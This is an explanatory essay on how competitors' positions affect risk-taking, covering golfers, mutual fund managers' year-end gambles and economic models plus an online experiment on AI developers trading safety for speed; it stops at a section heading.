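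Golfers might also treat the cut line as their reference point. Both explanations then predict more risk-taking outside it, but they differ about timing. Golfers who calculate should save a gamble that worsens their average score for the last few holes, whereas those who simply dislike being behind may take it at once. The rise in risk-taking late in Ozbeklik and Smith's matches therefore favours calculation. Around the cut, the extra willingness to go for the green was about the same throughout the first two rounds. Golfers may have disliked being outside the line, but those who calculate would also have had no reason to wait if going for the green does not raise their average score.

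The best evidence for loss aversion comes from cases where a gamble seems to make a golfer's position worse. Wake Forest University describes research by McFall on professionals who incurred a penalty with their first shot on a par five. They were much more likely than others to take a risky approach afterwards, and they had higher scores. A golfer with many holes left has little reason to accept a worse average score to recover a stroke or two. Some of the higher scores may reflect poor form, since golfers who hit a shot out of bounds are more likely to be playing badly that day.

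Neither explanation fits the closing holes well. Pope and Schweitzer suggest that par matters less in later rounds because golfers start to compare themselves with their rivals. If trailing a rival felt like a loss, golfers behind the leader should take more risks at the end, but Balsdon found little sign that they do. Second place may instead feel like a gain worth protecting, especially to a golfer who began the day in tenth. Researchers could test this by comparing golfers who climbed to a position with golfers who fell to it, when both have the same deficit and the same prizes at stake.

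## Mutual fund managers and the calendar year

A mutual fund pools many people's savings and invests them, often in shares. When a fund manager takes a gamble that fails, most of the lost money belongs to those savers, whereas a golfer who does the same loses his own strokes and prize money. Savers tend to choose funds that have recently done well.

Chen and colleagues measured this response in data on equity funds from 1999 to 2022. The top 5% of funds in each category had net inflows of nearly 12% of their assets over the following year, and inflows rose most sharply with performance within the top fifth. Fund companies usually charge a fixed percentage of the money they manage. A company that charges 0.5% on a $1 billion fund earns $5 million a year, and a 12% inflow adds $600,000.

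Managers share in these gains. *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, an article by Keith Brown and Laura Starks in strategy+business, describes how a bonus might work. In its example, managers whose return for the calendar year is in the top quarter of comparable funds receive a bonus equal to their salary. Those in the next quarter receive half as much, and those in the bottom half receive nothing, whether they finish just below the middle or last.

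Suppose that at the end of June a manager is three percentage points short of the return needed for a bonus. Investors often measure risk by annualised volatility, the standard deviation of returns scaled to a full year. If the fund's return relative to its rivals has an annualised volatility of 4%, its standard deviation over the remaining six months is 4/√2, or 2.8%. The manager has a 14% chance of earning the bonus. Doubling the volatility raises that chance to 30%.

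### Early evidence that trailing funds gamble

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested this prediction on 334 growth-oriented funds. According to the article in strategy+business, they treated each year from 1980 to 1991 as a separate tournament. A fund was a winner if its return by midyear was above the median, and a loser if it was below. They divided each fund's volatility after midyear by its volatility before, and noted whether this ratio was above or below the median.

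If performance had no effect on risk, each of the four combinations would contain about a quarter of the funds. Instead, losers were more likely than winners to have a high ratio. The pattern was much stronger in the last few years of the period, and Brown and Starks connect this increase with the media's growing interest in fund rankings.

This method shows that losers raised their volatility *relative to* winners, but not which group changed its behaviour. The result would look the same whether losers took more risk or winners took less to protect their lead.

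Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, studied the shares owned by growth funds and growth-and-income funds from 1982 to 1992. They first estimated how a fund's inflow depended on its return, which showed whether a fund in a given position had reason to take more risk or less. They then compared each fund's holdings in September and December, and found that funds changed their risk in the direction these incentives implied.

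Leading funds did not always have an incentive to play safe. *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance* (Huang, Sialm and Zhang, 2009) summarises the results as showing that funds well ahead of their peers also had reason to take more risk, to appear on lists of top performers. These funds could be ahead of most of their rivals but still behind in the contest for the largest prize.

### Why daily data gave a different answer

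Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, used daily returns from 1985 to 1995, whereas earlier researchers had used monthly returns. Losing funds seemed to raise their risk relative to winning ones when risk was measured with monthly returns, but this difference disappeared with daily returns.

Daily returns measure volatility much more precisely than monthly returns. Half a year has only six monthly returns, and a standard deviation calculated from six values is typically off by about 30%. With 125 daily returns, the typical error is about 6%.

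Imprecision alone would not make losers look riskier than winners, however. Busse traces the difference to a bias in the monthly figures, which arises when one day's return is correlated with the next. Suppose a fund's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%. Over a month of 21 trading days, uncorrelated daily returns would give a standard deviation of √21, or 4.6%. If each day's return has a correlation of 0.1 with the previous day's, gains and losses build up and the monthly standard deviation rises to 5.0%. If this correlation increased for losing funds in the second half of the year, they would appear to take more risk in monthly data even though their daily volatility had not changed.

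Busse's result weakens the findings of Brown and colleagues more than those of Chevalier and Ellison, who looked at what funds held. Holdings also give better evidence of what managers chose to do, because a fund's volatility can rise without any decision by the manager when the shares it already owns become more volatile.

The studies also measured different risks. Chevalier and Ellison measured tracking error, the difference between a fund's return and that of a benchmark such as the whole market. Tracking error fits the theory better than total volatility does, because a fund can overtake its rivals only by investing differently from them. Chen and colleagues mention a study by Chen and Pennacchi in which trailing funds increased their tracking error but not necessarily their total volatility. Busse's findings and those of Chevalier and Ellison could therefore both be right.

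### Comparing both ends with the middle

Chen and colleagues also used daily returns, but they compared leaders and trailing funds with a middle group, which shows more clearly which funds changed their risk-taking. They ranked funds within 12 categories at the end of June and treated the top fifth as leaders and the bottom fifth as trailing. Funds in the middle lowered their annualised volatility by 1.981 percentage points between the first and second halves of the year. Leaders lowered theirs by 0.421 points more than the middle group, and trailing funds by 0.337 points more.

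Leading funds reduced their risk, as the theory predicts, but trailing funds also reduced theirs when the theory predicts an increase. In Chen and colleagues' own model, every fund starts the year with as much risk as it can take, so trailing funds cannot increase their risk, but they have no reason to reduce it either.

The two cuts differ by only 0.084 points, while the average fund's volatility is 20%. Comparing only the leaders with the trailing funds would therefore show almost no difference, much as Busse found.

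The leaders also differed widely from one another, which the average doesn't show. The next table shows how much they changed their volatility compared with the middle group. The second column compares July to December with the first half of the year, and the third covers December alone, with the funds ranked again at the end of November.

| Position among similar funds | July to December (percentage points) | December (percentage points) |
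|---|---|---|
| In the top 20% but not the top 10% | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| In the top 10% but not the top 5% | +0.01 | −1.14 |
| In the top 5% | −1.90 | −2.27 |

Almost all of the leaders' average cut in risk in the second half of the year comes from the top 5%. This supports Chen and colleagues' prediction that only a leader with a large enough lead should protect it. The same lead is also safer when less time remains, which would explain why more of the leaders had become cautious by December.

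Chen and colleagues also estimate that a fund ten percentage points further ahead cuts its volatility by an extra 6.3 points. Few funds had such a lead. The median leader was 1.53 points above the boundary of the top fifth, and a leader at the 95th percentile was 3.35 points above it. The estimate implies that the second of these funds would cut its volatility by about 1.1 points more than the first.

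Another explanation is that unusually high volatility tends to fall back by itself. Funds with very volatile returns are more likely to finish June near the top or the bottom, so both groups might become calmer afterwards without any decision by their managers. Chen and colleagues reply that the size of the gap matters much more among leaders than among trailing funds, whereas an automatic effect should be similar at both ends. This is a good reason to believe that leaders protect their position, but the smaller fall in trailing funds' volatility could still be automatic.

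### The threat of dismissal

Chen and colleagues suggest that trailing managers may fear losing their jobs. A manager who might be dismissed after a very bad year has something to lose, unlike the loser of a simple tournament.

In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), Chevalier and Ellison followed the careers of 453 managers who ran funds between 1992 and 1994. In an average year, 15.5% of them lost their position and either disappeared from the industry's records or moved to a job managing less money. Chevalier and Ellison call this termination, although some managers may have left by choice. A return ten percentage points below average raised the chance of termination by about seven percentage points for a manager of average age (about 44) and by 14 points for one ten years younger.

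Young managers' chance of being fired rose steeply as their returns fell below the market's, but changed little as their returns rose above it. Suppose that a young manager has a 10% chance of losing the job after matching the market, 24% after falling ten points short and 9% after beating it by ten points. A gamble with equal chances of winning or losing ten points raises the average risk of being fired from 10% to 16.5%.

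Younger managers took less risk unrelated to the overall market and held more conventional portfolios. Fear of dismissal would explain this, but their employers may also have allowed them less freedom.

The threat of dismissal can also encourage gambling, if a manager expects to lose the job anyway. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* reports that funds with the worst and best past performance take the most risk, and that this U-shaped pattern is more pronounced among younger managers. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, doubt that gambling for resurrection appeals to managers who think about their next job, because a catastrophic year could keep them out of the industry for good.

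The U shape is hard to reconcile with the cuts in risk that Chen and colleagues found at both ends of the ranking. Fear of dismissal could explain either more risk or less, so researchers testing that explanation need to specify in advance when each should occur.

### Rising and falling markets

Kempf and colleagues provide such a test. When share prices rise, savers put more money into funds, successful managers earn large bonuses, and companies open new funds that need managers. When prices fall, bonuses shrink, companies close funds, and dismissed managers have more trouble finding another job. Trailing managers should therefore gamble in rising markets and play safe in falling ones.

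For example, suppose a gamble raises a manager's chance of a bonus by 15 percentage points and the chance of dismissal by five. In a good year, the bonus is $200,000 and dismissal would cost the manager $400,000. The gamble then adds $30,000 to the manager's expected bonus and $20,000 to the expected loss from dismissal, so the manager should take it. In a bad year, the bonus is $100,000 and dismissal would cost $800,000. The same gamble then adds $15,000 to the expected bonus and $40,000 to the expected loss, so the manager should turn it down.

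Kempf and colleagues used 18,924 annual observations of American equity funds from 1980 to 2003. To measure the risk that managers intended to take, they calculated how volatile each fund's portfolio from the second half of the year would have been in the first half. This excludes changes in risk that happened only because the shares themselves became more or less volatile.

Kempf and colleagues counted a market as falling if its return was negative by midyear, as it was in seven of the 24 years. In those years, the best-ranked managers raised their intended volatility by 1.6 percentage points more than the worst-ranked managers did; average volatility was 15.2%. In rising markets, the worst-ranked managers raised theirs more. The difference was statistically significant in the predicted direction in 17 years and in the opposite direction in one. When all the years were combined, the two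 effects cancelled out and rank seemed to have no influence.

The size of the market's return mattered as well as its direction. For each additional ten percentage points of market return by midyear, the worst-ranked managers' volatility was about one point higher relative to that of the best-ranked.

This may explain why Brown and colleagues found no effect from 1980 to 1985 and a clear one from 1986 to 1991. By Kempf and colleagues' definition, the market fell in two of the first six years and in none of the next six. If a market counts as rising only when it beats the return on safe assets, it failed to rise in three of the first six years and one of the next six.

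A tendency for risk to return to normal could produce the same pattern. Cautious funds usually lag in a rising market, so the losers at midyear are often funds with unusually low risk. In a falling market, they are often funds with unusually high risk. If both later moved back towards their usual level, losers would seem to gamble in rising markets and play safe in falling ones, even if no manager was thinking about bonuses or dismissal. Kempf and colleagues still found their result after allowing for managers correcting unexpected risk, but this adjustment does not cover managers who deliberately began the year with an unusual portfolio.

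Other evidence suggests that the incentive itself changed. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* finds that, before 2000, poor performers took more risk towards the end of the year, but that they did not do so afterwards. It also finds that managers changed their risk less as the rewards for top performance became less convex. Chen and colleagues' data begin in 1999, so their trailing funds may have had less reason to gamble than the funds Brown and colleagues studied.

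The same research finds that poor performers gamble *less* when average performance is high, which fits badly with the explanation based on rising markets. Kempf and colleagues cite a study by Kempf and Ruenzi in which losers raised their risk more than winners before 1996 but less from 1997 onwards. They also mention that Jans and Otten's *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry* (2005) found similarly unstable behaviour among British funds. They suggest that the threat of dismissal had come to outweigh the hope of a bonus, but by their own count markets were still rising in 1997, 1998 and 1999.

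A manager's record may also affect which incentive matters more. Javadekar (2016) finds that managers with excellent track records respond mainly to the prospect of new money. They are presumably less likely to lose their jobs after one bad year.

In *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Melton, Zorn and DeFusco found no sign of tournament behaviour among global and international equity funds. Overall, the evidence that funds with a large lead become cautious is stronger than the evidence that trailing funds generally take more risk.

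### Who pays for the gamble

Of the contests discussed so far, competition among fund managers is the closest commercial case of risk taken at other people's expense. A manager whose gamble fails can lose a bonus or a job, but the savers bear nearly all of the investment loss. They also receive most of the gain if the gamble succeeds, so they are harmed by gambles that are poor on average or riskier than they wanted.

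Suppose a company charges 0.5% a year on a $1 billion fund, and its manager takes a gamble that gains 10% or loses 12% with equal chances. If the gamble succeeds, new investment adds another 12% to the enlarged fund. If it fails, nobody withdraws. The fund then grows to $1.232 billion or shrinks to $880 million, and the annual fee becomes $6.16 million or $4.4 million. The expected fee is therefore $5.28 million, which is $280,000 more than without the gamble, although the gamble costs the original savers $10 million on average. The company would still gain unless savers withdrew more than about 13% of the remaining money after a failure.

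Huang and colleagues looked for such losses in 2,335 American equity funds between 1980 and 2006. They calculated how volatile each fund's current portfolio would have been over the previous three years, and compared this with the volatility of the fund's actual returns. After adjustment for market risk and investment style, the funds that had increased their risk most later earned 2.6% a year less than expected, compared with 0.7% less than expected for funds with stable risk. On savings of $10,000, the difference is about $190 a year.

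These figures cover every fund that increased its risk, whatever its rank, so they do not isolate gambles by trailing managers. Less skilled managers might also be more likely to change their strategy. The extra risk would then be a sign of low ability rather than the cause of the losses.

Two further results suggest that incentives play a part. Funds that charged above-average fees, and so had more to gain from new money, were more likely to increase risk sharply (14.7% did so, compared with 10.5% of cheaper funds), and they performed worse afterwards. The losses came mainly from concentrated bets on particular companies or industries. Funds that moved cash into shares, or bought shares that follow the market more strongly, did only slightly worse. Managers need concentrated bets to get well ahead of rivals, but these bets expose savers to a risk they could have avoided by diversifying.

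Savers who own many funds are partly protected, because one manager's success can offset another's failure. Fang and colleagues argue that the extra risk therefore falls mainly on people with few investments. They also argue that these people often like a small chance of a large gain, which convex prizes encourage managers to pursue. Such savers may accept a lower average return for that chance. But a manager who changes the portfolio in July does so without asking them, and they may learn of the change only after the gamble has failed.

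## Models and an experiment on races between AI developers

When a fund manager's gamble fails, the fund's investors bear most of the loss. If a company building advanced AI neglects safety, a failure could also harm its rivals and people outside the race. Several researchers have modelled races between such companies. As in a tournament, most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, but the contestants face a different choice.

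### A choice of speed instead of spread

A tournament contestant who takes risk widens the spread of possible results. In the AI-race models, contestants choose between speed and safety. Skipping a safety test is certain to save time, so it raises a contestant's average progress but also adds a chance of disaster.

This means that the leader can gain too. In the earlier contest, the person who is a point behind wins 16% of the time. If only that person took a shortcut worth half a point, that chance would rise to 31%. If only the leader took it, the leader's chance would rise from 84% to 93%, whereas a wider spread with the same average would lower it. If both took it, each would win as often as before, but a disaster would be more likely.

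Cutting safety is therefore closer to effort in the Lazear–Rosen model than to a gamble. It improves average performance but has a downside, and contestants have the most reason to do it when the contest is close. In the simplest models, the downside arises only if the contestant wins and then deploys an unsafe system. Liu's research race also includes a risky move that raises average progress, but a contestant whose move fails only loses ground.

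The other difference is that a disaster harms everyone, so even a contestant who stays out of the race can suffer from a rival's mistake. In an ordinary race, a contestant who stays out avoids the losses from failure.

### Who cuts corners when one team is ahead

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster.

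A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses

leader's safety = (lead in capability) / e,

up to a maximum of 1. For example, suppose that e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, so its safety is 0.4. The trailing team draws level on score by choosing a safety of 0.2. If it cut safety slightly more, it would win and have a 20% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of receiving 0.5. Both options are worth 0.2, so it has no reason to go further.

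The leader's safety falls to 0.04 when its lead is 0.02, which makes disaster almost certain, but it takes no risk once its lead is 0.5 or more. The trailing team always chooses less safety than the leader, but it never wins, so its low safety does harm only by pressuring the leader.

The result changes when each team knows only its own capability. With two teams and e = 0.5, a team of capability 0.3 chooses a safety of 0.2, and one of capability 1.2 chooses 0.8. The weaker team will probably lose, so it seldom bears the risk it chose. The stronger team will probably win anyway, so choosing less safety would endanger its own success.

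Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not always. Suppose teams know only their own capability, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72%. If capability instead ranges from 0 to 5, the same change lowers the chance from 3% to about 1%, because the winner of a larger field is more likely to be strong enough to be careful and still win.

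These percentages depend on arbitrary units, so they are not forecasts about real AI. The comparison between close and uneven races is more useful, but it rests on the assumption that the highest score always wins.

### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. In their model, two states compete, and a state whose score is D higher than its rival's wins with probability

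1 / (1 + exp(−mD)).

They call m the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and almost always if m is 100.

The next table compares safety levels when both states know the gap between them and e is 0.9. The values in the columns without luck come from the formulas for a perfectly decisive race, and those in the columns with luck come from solving the equations for m = 10.

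| Lead in capability | Leader's safety, no luck | Trailing state's safety, no luck | Leader's safety, with luck | Trailing state's safety, with luck | Chance of disaster, with luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 3% | 38% | 18% | 68% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 7% | 62% | 18% | 45% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 10% | 99% | 21% | 9% |

When luck affects the outcome, the trailing state sometimes wins, so its low safety is a direct danger. But falling further behind hardly changes how careful it is. The difference between a close race and an uneven one comes mostly from the leader, which can be much more careful when its lead is large.

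More luck also makes evenly matched states more careful. In this model, each chooses a safety of 2/(m × e), capped at 1, so safety doubles from 22% to 44% when m falls from 10 to 5 and luck matters more. This happens for the same reason that more luck usually lowers effort in a tournament. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive, and so more dangerous, as a technology matures and researchers learn which steps will work.

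Knowing a rival's capability can increase or reduce the danger, because two states compete less if they learn they are far apart in capability but cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that.

They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. The case shows how a leader that misjudges its position can behave like a trailing contestant. It is weaker evidence about safety, since building more missiles does not necessarily mean testing them less.

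The danger also grows if the loser can cause a disaster, for instance through an accident during its own tests. Part of the risk to each state then depends on the other, so its own care protects it less, and both states therefore take less care.

### When waiting makes the technology safer

In these models, each contestant chooses its level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models two states that can learn over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A state that waits may learn how to get the same performance at less risk.

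Whether a trailing state waits depends on how much it minds losing and how good its present technology is. Suppose it values victory at 0, defeat at −80 and a disaster at −100. If it acts now, it has a 39% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. In the remaining 50% of cases, the attempt fails harmlessly and the leader wins. Acting is therefore worth −51 on average, while waiting means certain defeat, worth −80, so the state acts. If it valued defeat at −20, acting would be worth −21, and it would wait.

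A close race can therefore be safer than an uneven one. A trailing state with high enmity and reasonably effective technology takes the extra risk while it is behind. Once it has caught up, it can use a better-understood version of the technology and has a fair chance of winning without that risk. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, the trailing state waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the first kind of state to a runner who is behind but still close enough to win by cheating.

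This seems to contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a level race is the most dangerous. The results differ because catching up in the older model only brings the contestants' scores closer, while in the newer one it also gives the trailing state knowledge that makes the technology safer. So the effect of helping a trailing developer depends partly on whether it receives safety knowledge or just greater capability.

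In the newer model, the leader may also act early to end the race before a reckless rival causes a disaster. Making the technology safer can increase the total danger in this model. In one example with low enmity, both states wait while one is ahead if the risk from using their most powerful versions of the technology is above about 20%. If the risk is below about 17%, they use those versions at every stage. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make each use safer but also make both states willing to take the risk.

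These results describe the safest equilibrium, but real states might settle on a worse one. The model also has only three levels of knowledge, so it cannot show how close a trailing state must be before it becomes dangerous.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

Other researchers study how much safety the whole industry gives up, regardless of which firm is ahead. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to build AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

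In their model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the total towards speed. A simple contest shows why this can happen. If a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed, a firm with no rivals can't improve its chance by becoming 1% faster. With one equal rival, becoming 1% faster raises its chance by about 0.5% of its former value, and with nine equal rivals, by about 0.9%. So speed becomes more attractive as the number of firms rises, even though the industry has no more to spend.

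The tournament models also predicted that contestants take more risk when they have more rivals, but in those models they do so to get an exceptional result. Here, each firm moves money from safety to speed to take some of its rivals' chance of winning, so AGI arrives sooner and with a greater risk of catastrophe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. With fewer firms, one that reaches AGI can expect to gain. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

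Suppose that AGI has a 60% chance of working and bringing its developer 100, and a 40% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 200. The developer's expected result is −20. A firm that stays out while its rival builds AGI gets no prize but faces the same catastrophe, so its expected result is −80. If it races and has a 50% chance of winning, its expected result is −50. It therefore races, although both firms would be better off if neither raced.

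This is one possible explanation for why the head of an AI company might warn of catastrophe and still invest heavily. A firm in this position could sincerely support rules that slowed everyone down. But a firm that expected the rules to hurt its rivals more could make the same public statements, so they do not confirm the model.

In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Extra resources increase the risk when there are many firms, but can reduce it when there are few, because firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in an industry with many firms and raise it in one with few.

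A firm can also help itself by committing to caution, because rivals that believe the commitment slow down in response. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety first could have a similar effect on private firms. All these conclusions assume that speed and safety compete for the same resources. If safety research also made a product more useful, firms would have less reason to cut it.

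### Early deployment, liability and shared prizes

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper revised in 2026, applies similar reasoning to the moment of deployment. Two contestants each have a system that they could put into use. The first to do so pays a cost I and takes most of a prize V if the system is safe, which happens with probability π. If it is not safe, each contestant loses D. When the loser gets no part of the prize, the two expected payoffs are

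first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

the other contestant: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a contestant compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But the first to deploy expects an overall gain only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

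With the odds and losses from the previous example and a deployment cost of 12, the region covers prizes from 20 to about 153. The prize is 100, so both contestants want to deploy first, although the one who does expects to lose 32. A worse catastrophe would widen the region without deterring either contestant. If each contestant would lose 400 instead of 200 in a catastrophe, the upper limit would rise to about 287 and the lower limit would stay at 20.

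The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one contestant holds back, the other deploys at once with the same chance of success. If holding back led the rival to wait too, both would have more time for safety research, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan mentions a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a catastrophe would exceed the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes contestants who have not yet started racing. The main dispute is whether real developers could still coordinate after starting, and neither model can settle it.

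The size of the catastrophe also matters if a contestant thinks one system is safer than the other. Someone who gives their own system a 60% chance of working and the rival's 50% has an extra reason to deploy first, which grows with D. In the example, this reason would be enough to make them deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Someone who thought the rival's system was safer would need a larger prize before deploying first. Greater fear of a catastrophe therefore makes developers more likely to hurry only if they also think their own system is safer than the rival's.

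Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to share the prize. If the loser received 40% of a prize of 100, both contestants would expect to lose 56, and neither would gain by going first. Closing the region for prizes of every size would require giving the loser about 47%.

The other remedy is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay if it causes a catastrophe. With a prize of 100, an extra payment of 120 would remove the advantage of going first. Tan's general figure for the payment is 2D, the combined loss of the two contestants, which is 400 in this case.

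No one could enforce liability after a catastrophe that destroyed the legal system. Tan argues that liability would still deter developers, because they cannot know in advance whether a failure would be that severe. The argument is reasonable for failures that a company and the courts would survive. But a company with assets of 50 cannot pay 120, so liability might also require insurance or a deposit.

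Tan also predicts that smaller disasters would not stop the race. In the example, a warning that halved the chance of success to 30% would raise the lower limit of the region from 20 to 40, so contestants would still deploy for a prize of 100. A disaster that led governments to impose new rules could have a larger effect, but only by changing the payoffs.

### A race between pairs of online participants

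In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, and each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

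The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and the two shared the prize if they tied. Players also earned small amounts in each round, and choosing Unsafe earned them 1.4 units more than choosing Safe, whatever the other player did.

Unsafe choices created a risk of a setback, in which the player lost everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a player who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it did not harm the other player.

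The next table shows what a player could expect to earn, in units, if both kept to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum of 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whether the rival plays Safe or Unsafe. At 60% and 90%, a player with these two options does best by matching the rival, and both players earn much more if they settle on Safe.

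Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the predictions that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's willingness to gamble would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels, and their choices in an earlier gambling task did not predict how they played the race.

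The researchers added the 10% version later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other versions is significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups were not very similar, since 69% of the players in the 10% version came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version.

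### Whether falling behind caused unsafe choices

The claim in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers planned after seeing their original predictions fail. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants to estimate how a player's choice depended on both players' last moves and the distance between the players.

In simple versions of the analysis, players who were further *ahead* were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though not significantly at the 5% level. Players who were further behind were more likely to choose it only when the analysis let the effect of position vary with the players' last moves. The main coefficient is then −0.296 (p = 0.048) if the analysis also controls for the player's first choice in the race, and −0.238 (p = 0.113) if it does not. A coefficient of −0.296 means that if a player who was level would choose Unsafe half the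 time, one who was a step behind would choose it about 57% of the time.

That coefficient applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. Adding the other terms gives the effect of being one step further ahead in each situation. A negative number means that players chose Unsafe more often when they were further behind.

| Last round | Allowing for first choice | Not allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
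| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | −0.238 |
| Player chose Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | −0.037 |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | +0.210 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | +0.249 |

The sign of the effect reverses after a player's own Unsafe choice. The term that produces this reversal (+0.466 in the first column, p = 0.011) has stronger statistical support than the main coefficient. The paper's title best fits decisions that follow a player's own Safe choice, which are a minority because players chose Unsafe more than half the time.

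This does not rule out that falling behind makes players take more risk. Unsafe choices move a player forward, so people who habitually choose Unsafe tend to be ahead, which could hide the effect. Among the students in Stavanger, the boldest tended to fall behind, which could exaggerate the effect instead.

Trailing players also had a reason to choose Unsafe besides catching up. The loser could not suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect the extra 1.4 units a round at no risk. With a maximum risk of 90%, a player could even earn more by staying behind. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player who chose Safe once and then Unsafe would finish half a step behind and earn about 17 units, compared with seven for a player who always matched the rival.

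The rival's last move is a more reliable predictor. In the simple analysis, a player who would choose Unsafe half the time after the rival plays Safe would choose it about 70% of the time after the rival plays Unsafe. The effect also appears in every other version of the main analysis that includes the rival's last move. In the registered type of analysis, which allows some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe play than others, the effect is weaker and just misses significance (p = 0.057), and the effect of position is similarly uncertain (p = 0.064).

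Players may have copied an Unsafe move to keep pace, to retaliate or because they took it as a sign of what worked. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players imitate successful strategies, including strategies that copy the rival's last move. When players strongly favour whatever earns most, the model predicts almost no Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90%. Its predictions come close to the observed behaviour only when choices are much more random. The model shows that copying could sustain unsafe play, but does not establish why these players copied.

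A cleaner experiment would give one randomly chosen player a head start, as Nieken and Sliwka did, so that players' positions did not depend on their earlier choices. It could also make both players lose money when either has a setback. Without that change, the experiment tests how people respond to a rival's speed but leaves out the shared harm that distinguishes the AI-race models.

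## Whether the findings apply to AI companies

Players in the online race could take risks only by choosing Unsafe, but an AI company can take risks in several ways. It can make a research bet, for example by spending most of its computing power on an untested training method. It can make a financial bet, such as signing contracts for data centres that it can afford only if its next model sells well. It can also weaken its safety precautions by shortening tests, relaxing security or removing limits on what a model will do for its users.

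Research and financial bets resemble the gambles in tournament models because they widen the range of positions a company may end up in. The evidence that trailing contestants gamble more therefore applies directly to these bets. Weaker precautions mainly save time and money, so the evidence applies to them only if those savings improve a company's chance of catching up.

Often it would not. Suppose skipping a month of tests puts a company one month further forward, and luck typically changes the gap between two companies by three months (one standard deviation) before the race ends.

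| Company's position | Chance of winning if it tests | Chance if it alone skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months behind | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 3 months behind | 16% | 25% |
| Half a month behind | 43% | 57% |
| Half a month ahead | 57% | 69% |

Companies that are almost level have the most to gain, and the leader gains nearly as much as its closest rival.

A company far behind its rivals might still drop precautions to free people for a risky research project. The number of people could be large. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. A trailing company that moved staff the other way would have more researchers to try something new, but it might lose time if an accident forced it to stop work.

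### What the winner gets, and when

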